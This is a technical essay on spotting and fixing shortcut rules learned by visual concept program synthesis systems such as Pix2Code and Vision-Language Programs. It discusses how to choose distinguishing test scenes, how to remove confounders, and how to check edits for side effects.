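The standard deviation, s, was about 15 points in the study by Hurley and colleagues. At that value, an experiment with 30 people per group, or 120 in total, can detect a difference of about 11 points. With the standard deviation of 20 that Siu and colleagues found, the detectable difference is about 14 points, so the experiment could miss a modest benefit from naming the variables. Each person can read only a few programs before getting tired. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, participants took 25 minutes on average for two features. Different participants should therefore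 read different programs, so that the results don't depend on two or three rules that happen to be easy.

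## Checking for the wrong concept and correcting it

A reader can follow every step of a program and watch it classify every test image correctly, and it can still express the wrong rule. Pix2Code's program for "three blue objects and one more object of any kind" is an example. With the codes for color and blue filled in, its short form is

```
(λ (x) (gt? (count (map (λ (z) (index 5 z)) x) 1) 2))
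```

It never looks for a fourth object, although the language could express the intended rule by counting all the objects as well:

```
(λ (x) (and (gt? (count (map (λ (z) (index 5 z)) x) 1) 2)
            (gt? (length x) 3)))
```

### A perfect score for the wrong rule

The two programs agree on almost everything:

| Scene | Program found | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three blue objects and a gray one | true | true |
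| Four blue objects | true | true |
| Two blue objects and two gray ones | false | false |
| Three blue objects and nothing else | true | false |

CURI scenes contain two to five objects in eight colors, which allows 1,278 color combinations. The programs disagree on only one of them, shown in the last row of the table. As Wüst and colleagues point out, this task has no negative image with only three blue objects, so the program scores 100 percent.

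Random images would rarely show that scene. If every number of objects from two to five and every color were equally likely, it would come up once in 2,048 images. There would then be about a 2 percent chance of it appearing in any of the twenty negative support images or twenty negative test images.

A shortcut is a rule that fits the support images but is not the intended concept. *CURI* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, treats uncertainty about the intended concept as part of the problem, since "a plethora of candidate concepts" could explain the same observations.

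Pix2Code's faulty program for "all objects are metal and one is gray", described earlier, also did well on the original CURI test images. The three training runs averaged 96.9 percent there, so the faulty program must have scored about 91 percent if the other two runs were perfect.

The scenes made to test that concept with more objects test only half of the rule. Every positive scene is all metal with at least one gray object, and every negative scene has one rubber object among metal ones. A program that checked only that every object is metal would therefore score 100 percent with five, eight or ten objects. Testing the other half would require some negative scenes that are all metal with no gray object.

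Photographs cause the same trouble. The rule that Vision-Language Programs learned for "carrying a surfboard" from twenty images checks only for "holding", so it would accept someone holding a cup of coffee. With a hundred images, the same model, InternVL3-14B, led to

```
(or (exists_action_with_object (get_actions IMG) holding surfboard)
    (exists_action_with_object (get_actions IMG) standing surfboard))
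```

Both conditions now mention the surfboard, but the second is still doubtful. Some of the negative images show people standing near surfboards without carrying them, and a VLM might well describe these as "standing" with "surfboard". With the smaller InternVL3-8B, the second condition was "walking" with a surfboard, which is closer to carrying one. Wüst and colleagues attribute such shortcuts to ambiguous concepts and too few hard negatives, which are negative images that nearly fit the concept.

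More images mainly help rule out rules that are often wrong. A rule that is wrong on a tenth of images has almost no chance of fitting a hundred of them. The blue-objects program is wrong on only one image in 2,048, so it would fit a hundred random images 95 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of exposing it would require about 6,100 random images, though a single well-chosen image would also expose it.

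### Finding the scene that separates the rules

A computer can help to choose it. Suppose that every positive support image shows exactly three blue objects and one or two of other colors, and that no negative image has more than two blue objects. At least four rules then fit:

| Rule | Only three blue objects | Only four blue objects |
|---|---|---|
| At least three blue objects | true | true |
| At least three blue objects, and at least four objects in all | false | true |
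| At least three blue objects, and at least one of another color | false | false |
| Exactly three blue objects | true | false |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers for the two scenes, so labeling both is enough to tell the rules apart. Someone who wants three blue objects and one more of any kind will label the first scene false and the second true, which leaves only the rule that requires four objects in all. To label the second scene, that person must also decide whether the extra object can be blue, which they may not have considered.

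The general procedure has five steps:

1. Collect rules that fit the support images. The search can continue after its first success, and other random starting points may lead to other programs. Small changes to the program found are useful too, such as dropping a condition, changing a number by one, or moving an `or` inside a `forall`. If the user already has a rule in mind, it belongs on the list.
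2. Remove duplicates. "More than two" and "at least three" are the same rule, and no scene can separate them.
3. Search for scenes on which the remaining rules disagree. CURI has 96 kinds of object (8 colors × 3 shapes × 2 sizes × 2 materials). Ignoring positions, that makes about 79 million different scenes of two to five objects, few enough for a computer to try them all.
4. Choose the scene that divides the rules most evenly and ask someone who knows the concept to label it. Discard every rule that gives a different answer.
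5. Repeat until no disagreement that matters is left. Then add the new scenes and their labels to the support set, so that later searches have to respect them.

This is harder with photographs. A computer can work out that it needs a picture of someone holding something other than a surfboard, but somebody still has to find or generate it. The VLM must also describe the picture correctly, or the label will count against the wrong rule.

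### Reading compared with answering questions

Research on interactive program synthesis gives reasons to prefer this procedure to reading alone. In their work on FlashFill and related text tools, Le, Raza and colleagues (*Interactive Program Synthesis*, 2017) observed that reading a synthesized program did not give users enough confidence in it, even when they could program. This was partly because the programs were hard to read. One expert wrote of such a program, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

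The other part was uncertainty about unusual cases that users had not seen in their data. Better notation does not solve that, because even with a clear rule like "more than two blue objects", the reader still has to think of a scene with three blue objects and nothing else. If the computer supplies the scene, the reader only has to label it. In one of the studies, human checkers tended to approve rules, and labeling scenes also leaves less room for that tendency.

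In a 2015 experiment summarized by Le and colleagues, Mayer and colleagues compared three ways for users to arrive at the right program. Users could give more examples, choose among candidate programs paraphrased in English, or answer questions about cases where the two top-ranked programs gave different results. Answering questions got users to the right program much faster and left them much more confident than either of the other methods. The programs handled text rather than images, and confident users can still be wrong. Still, the comparison is evidence against relying on a one-sentence translation of a visual program.

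For FlashFill, Le's group automated the choice of questions. Their system samples 2,000 programs that fit the examples, groups them by their output on each row of data, and asks the user which output is correct. To choose a question q, it calculates

score(q) = min over answers r of (max over programs P that agree with r of h(P)),

where h(P) is a rank for how plausible the program is. A question scores well if every possible answer leaves at least one plausible program. This avoids spending questions on programs that nobody would want.

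In a simulation on 457 tasks, the system stopped with a wrong program in only two. In 113 others, it asked at least one question after it had found the right program. Compared with a user who checks the output row by row and corrects the first error, a user answering the questions had to look at fewer rows in 113 tasks, more in 71, and the same number in 273. The saving in effort was modest, and the stronger result is that the system rarely stopped too early.

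*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to safety requirements for systems such as autopilots and ventilators. A language model translates an English requirement into many candidate formulas in temporal logic. The user then sees short sequences of events, called traces, and accepts or rejects each one. For example, under one requirement, exceeding a sensor limit "shall latch an autopilot pullup". The system had nine candidate meanings for the quoted words, including that the pullup latches immediately, at the next step or eventually, and three traces were enough to settle on one.

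Their method looks for the trace t with the largest value of

min(number of candidates that allow t, number that forbid t).

The best possible trace removes half of the candidates whichever way the user answers. If every trace does this, narrowing n candidates to one takes about log₂ n answers, or about ten for a thousand candidates. An earlier method compared candidates in pairs and could need n − 1 answers. In the experiments, the most demanding requirement took 93 traces with the earlier method, while the new method never needed more than 11. The average saving was smaller, a factor of 1.7, because many requirements had only a few candidates.

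The answers in this test came from an expert's formula, so the test measures how many questions the method needs, not how well people answer them. A single wrong answer can permanently discard the right rule. Someone who answers each question correctly 95 percent of the time has only a 57 percent chance of getting eleven in a row right (0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57). Important distinctions are therefore worth testing with two different scenes.

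The right rule also has to be on the list. For 14 percent of the requirements, the language model produced no acceptable formula in a thousand attempts. Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' formulas to the candidates before they counted traces, so their results do not include this failure. Pix2Code has no expert formulas to add. If the intended rule is missing, the questions may lead to the best of the wrong rules. Asking the user about a few more scenes near the boundary of the last remaining rule can reveal this, because the user will disagree with how the rule classifies some of them.

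Reading a rule can still quickly show that it is absurd. On one puzzle about small metal cubes and small metal spheres, Vision-Language Programs, using the model Qwen3-VL, produced the rule "red object XOR not gold metallic cylinder", where XOR means that exactly one of the two conditions holds. The rule fits nineteen of the twenty support images, but most people would doubt it after reading it, without needing a carefully chosen scene to test it.

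### Removing a confounder

When a labelled scene rules out a program, the simplest correction is to add that scene to the support set and search again, which leaves other concepts unchanged. Wüst and colleagues instead describe changes to Pix2Code's library, which affect every later search. They describe removing building blocks, adding new ones, and modifying existing ones by rewriting them or changing how readily the search uses them. They tested removal and addition.

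To test removal, they built CURI-Hans, a dataset with a confounder, which is a feature that happens to accompany the concept in the support images. The concept was "all objects are metal and there exists a cube", but every object in the positive support images was also cyan. The main text describes all support objects as cyan, but the appendix limits this to the positive images, and color could separate positive from negative images only if the appendix is right. In the test images, objects could have any color.

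"All objects are cyan" fits the support images and is much shorter than the intended rule. Unlike in the blue-objects task, ordinary test images reveal the problem, because their objects are not all cyan. Both Pix2Code and the neural network it was compared with scored poorly, though Pix2Code was affected slightly less.

The researchers then deleted the numbers for color and cyan from Pix2Code's language, along with the learned functions and stored training solutions that used them. They retrained the code model on what remained, and Pix2Code then scored 100 percent on the test images. This test covered one task with one confounder, so it shows that such a repair can work but not how often it will.

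Before deleting cyan, Wüst's group had to give each attribute value a number of its own, because in the usual coding 7 stands for both cyan and the position of an object's material, which the program needs to check for metal. The published table gives cyan and cube the same number, which seems to be a misprint. Deleting cyan would then also have deleted the code for cubes, which the concept requires, and the list of primitives for this experiment goes up to 14, one higher than the table. If the codes after cyan should each be one higher, cube is 10 and metal is 14.

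Even with separate codes for the values, 5 still stood for both the position of color and the color yellow, so deleting it removed the direct way to look up any color. Four of the eight training concepts involve color, including "all objects are blue", and the repaired system lost the natural way to express them.

Nor did the deletion make the shortcut impossible. The language still contains `+`, so a program can calculate the missing numbers:

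```
(λ (x) (forall (λ (u) (eq? (index (+ 4 1) u) (+ 8 1))) x))
```

This again means "all objects are cyan". It has eleven symbols instead of seven, which is still fewer than the intended rule's fifteen. The search evidently did not use this workaround, perhaps because it had not been trained to use sums as positions or color codes. A guarantee would require blocking access to the color itself, for example by leaving it out of the scene descriptions for this task.

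A narrower repair would be to add one positive image with a red metal cube and a blue metal sphere. This image would rule out "all objects are cyan" while leaving color available for other concepts.

### Adding functions for counting

To improve Pix2Code's poor results on CURI's counting concepts, Wüst and colleagues added four functions to the trained system's library, which count how many objects have a given size, color, shape or material. The one for color is

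```
(λ (x) (λ (y) (count (map (λ (z) (index 5 z)) y) x)))
```

After one more round of training, accuracy on the counting split rose from 55.5 percent to nearly 90.

The functions consist entirely of building blocks that Pix2Code already had, so they did not add any rules that it could not have expressed before. They made those rules shorter. If the new function is called `count_color`, "there are exactly three gray objects" changes from

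```
(eq? (count (map (λ (z) (index 5 z)) x) 0) 3)
```

to

```
(eq? (count_color 0 x) 3)
```

The first version has nine slots to fill and the second has five. By the same crude count as before, the number of combinations falls from about 61 trillion to 79 million.

Each unsolved concept counts as 50 percent, so to average near 90 percent, the repaired system must have found programs for roughly four-fifths of the test concepts, up from about a third before. Most of the gain must therefore come from finding programs for concepts that had none, rather than from correcting wrong rules.

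The experiment demonstrates well that a small change to the language can make a failing search succeed. It is weaker evidence that users can diagnose such problems by reading programs, because the failing tasks belonged to a split called "counting" and nobody had to read a program to guess what was missing. The researchers also designed the functions for this kind of task and then tested them on it, and they gave the neural network no comparable help.

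### Editing the vocabulary of Vision-Language Programs

Two edits to Vision-Language Programs, both tested on the rendered scenes of CLEVR-Hans3, use the same approach with words instead of numbers. Because InternVL3 often left sizes out of its scene descriptions, Wüst and colleagues added four functions that query the VLM about size directly. One checks whether the image contains a given object with a given property that is "relatively small in size compared to the other objects".

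Accuracy rose to 96 percent. The paper describes the problem for the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 but reports this result for the 14-billion version. Both had scored about 74 percent before.

The gain comes with a loss of readability. For "small metal cube and small metal sphere", a program can now query the VLM once about small metal cubes and once about small metal spheres, then join the answers with `and`. Each answer relies on the VLM to check that size, material and shape all belong to the same object, and anyone reading the program has to trust that check.

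The other edit concerned Qwen3-VL, whose programs sometimes relied on the colors red and gold. The researchers looked at the support images, judged that these colors were shortcuts, and removed both words from the list of properties. Performance improved by 13.3 percent. If that means percentage points, the gain equals eight of the 60 test images.

This removal is much more selective than deleting color altogether, but words can overlap in meaning. A VLM might call a shiny yellow object "gold", and removing that word could then damage a rule about yellow objects. The three tasks together involve color, shape, size and material, so results for each task would be more informative than one overall figure.

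### What an editor has to know

Each of these repairs depended on knowledge that did not come from the program:

| Repair | What the editor had to know | What inspection could show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove color and cyan | Color is irrelevant to the concept | The program tests color |
| Add counting functions | The failing concepts involve counting | Few programs count correctly |
| Add questions about size | Size is relevant to the rules | The VLM's descriptions omit size |
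| Remove red and gold | These two colors are irrelevant | The programs test for them |

In the cyan task, the support images and the program could have been exactly the same if "all objects are cyan" had been the intended concept. Removing color would then have made a correct answer wrong. An editor can read the program to see which feature the rule uses, but needs to know the concept or have more labelled images to tell whether the rule should use it.

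This is a problem for a system meant to discover concepts without supervision, because people can't tell which of the rules that fit are shortcuts unless they already know what the positive images have in common.

Wüst and colleagues support the claim that people can easily revise programs by citing research from 2021 on programs that steer a simulated robot around a grid. In that work, people with a basic understanding of programming edited flawed programs for three tasks. Three edits raised the reward, a score for how well the robot did, by 97 percent on average, and five raised it by 125 percent.

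So people without much expertise can improve a synthesized program by editing its text. The experiment gives more direct evidence of this than the Pix2Code repairs, which the system's own developers made. But it was small, with three participants listed in the acknowledgements. The reward also cannot exceed 1, so an average gain of 125 percent means at least one program started below 0.45 and had a lot of room to improve.

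The robot tasks also have goals that are easy to state, such as picking up a marker from every square, so someone editing a program can compare what it does with what it should do. Someone editing a visual concept needs an equally clear idea of the concept. Robot movement commands are also probably easier to follow than nested functions about numbered attributes.

### Testing for side effects

A repair can fix one concept and break others, so testing only the repaired concept is not enough. The concepts most at risk are those that used whatever the editor changed. After the CURI-Hans repair, these are the four training concepts that involve color. The system may fail to find programs for them, or may find new programs that fit the support images by accident.

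Unrelated concepts need checking too. New functions give the search more options, and retraining changes which ones it tries first. Adding four counting functions could therefore make the search slower to find a rule about shapes, even though the language can still express that rule.

Accuracy alone may not reveal the damage done by an edit. A computer can run the old and new versions of the program on many generated scenes and list the scenes on which they disagree. Someone who knows the concept then labels a few of those scenes. The same procedure distinguishes between rival rules.

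Pix2Code's results vary a great deal between training runs, and this variation can look like a side effect of the edit or hide a real one. So the comparison needs several runs with the edit and several without it. The runs without the edit should get the same amount of extra training. Otherwise, a gain like the one on counting could come partly from the additional round.

The final test should use concepts that the editor did not have in mind. For the counting functions, "there are more blue objects than gray ones" would be a good choice. The new function can express it as

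```
(gt? (count_color 1 x) (count_color 0 x))
```

but the search would have to combine two counts instead of comparing one with a fixed number.

After removing a confounder, the editor has to look for rival rules again, even if the new program no longer mentions that confounder. If the positive images in CURI-Hans had all contained a large object as well, deleting cyan could have led the search to "there exists a large object" instead.
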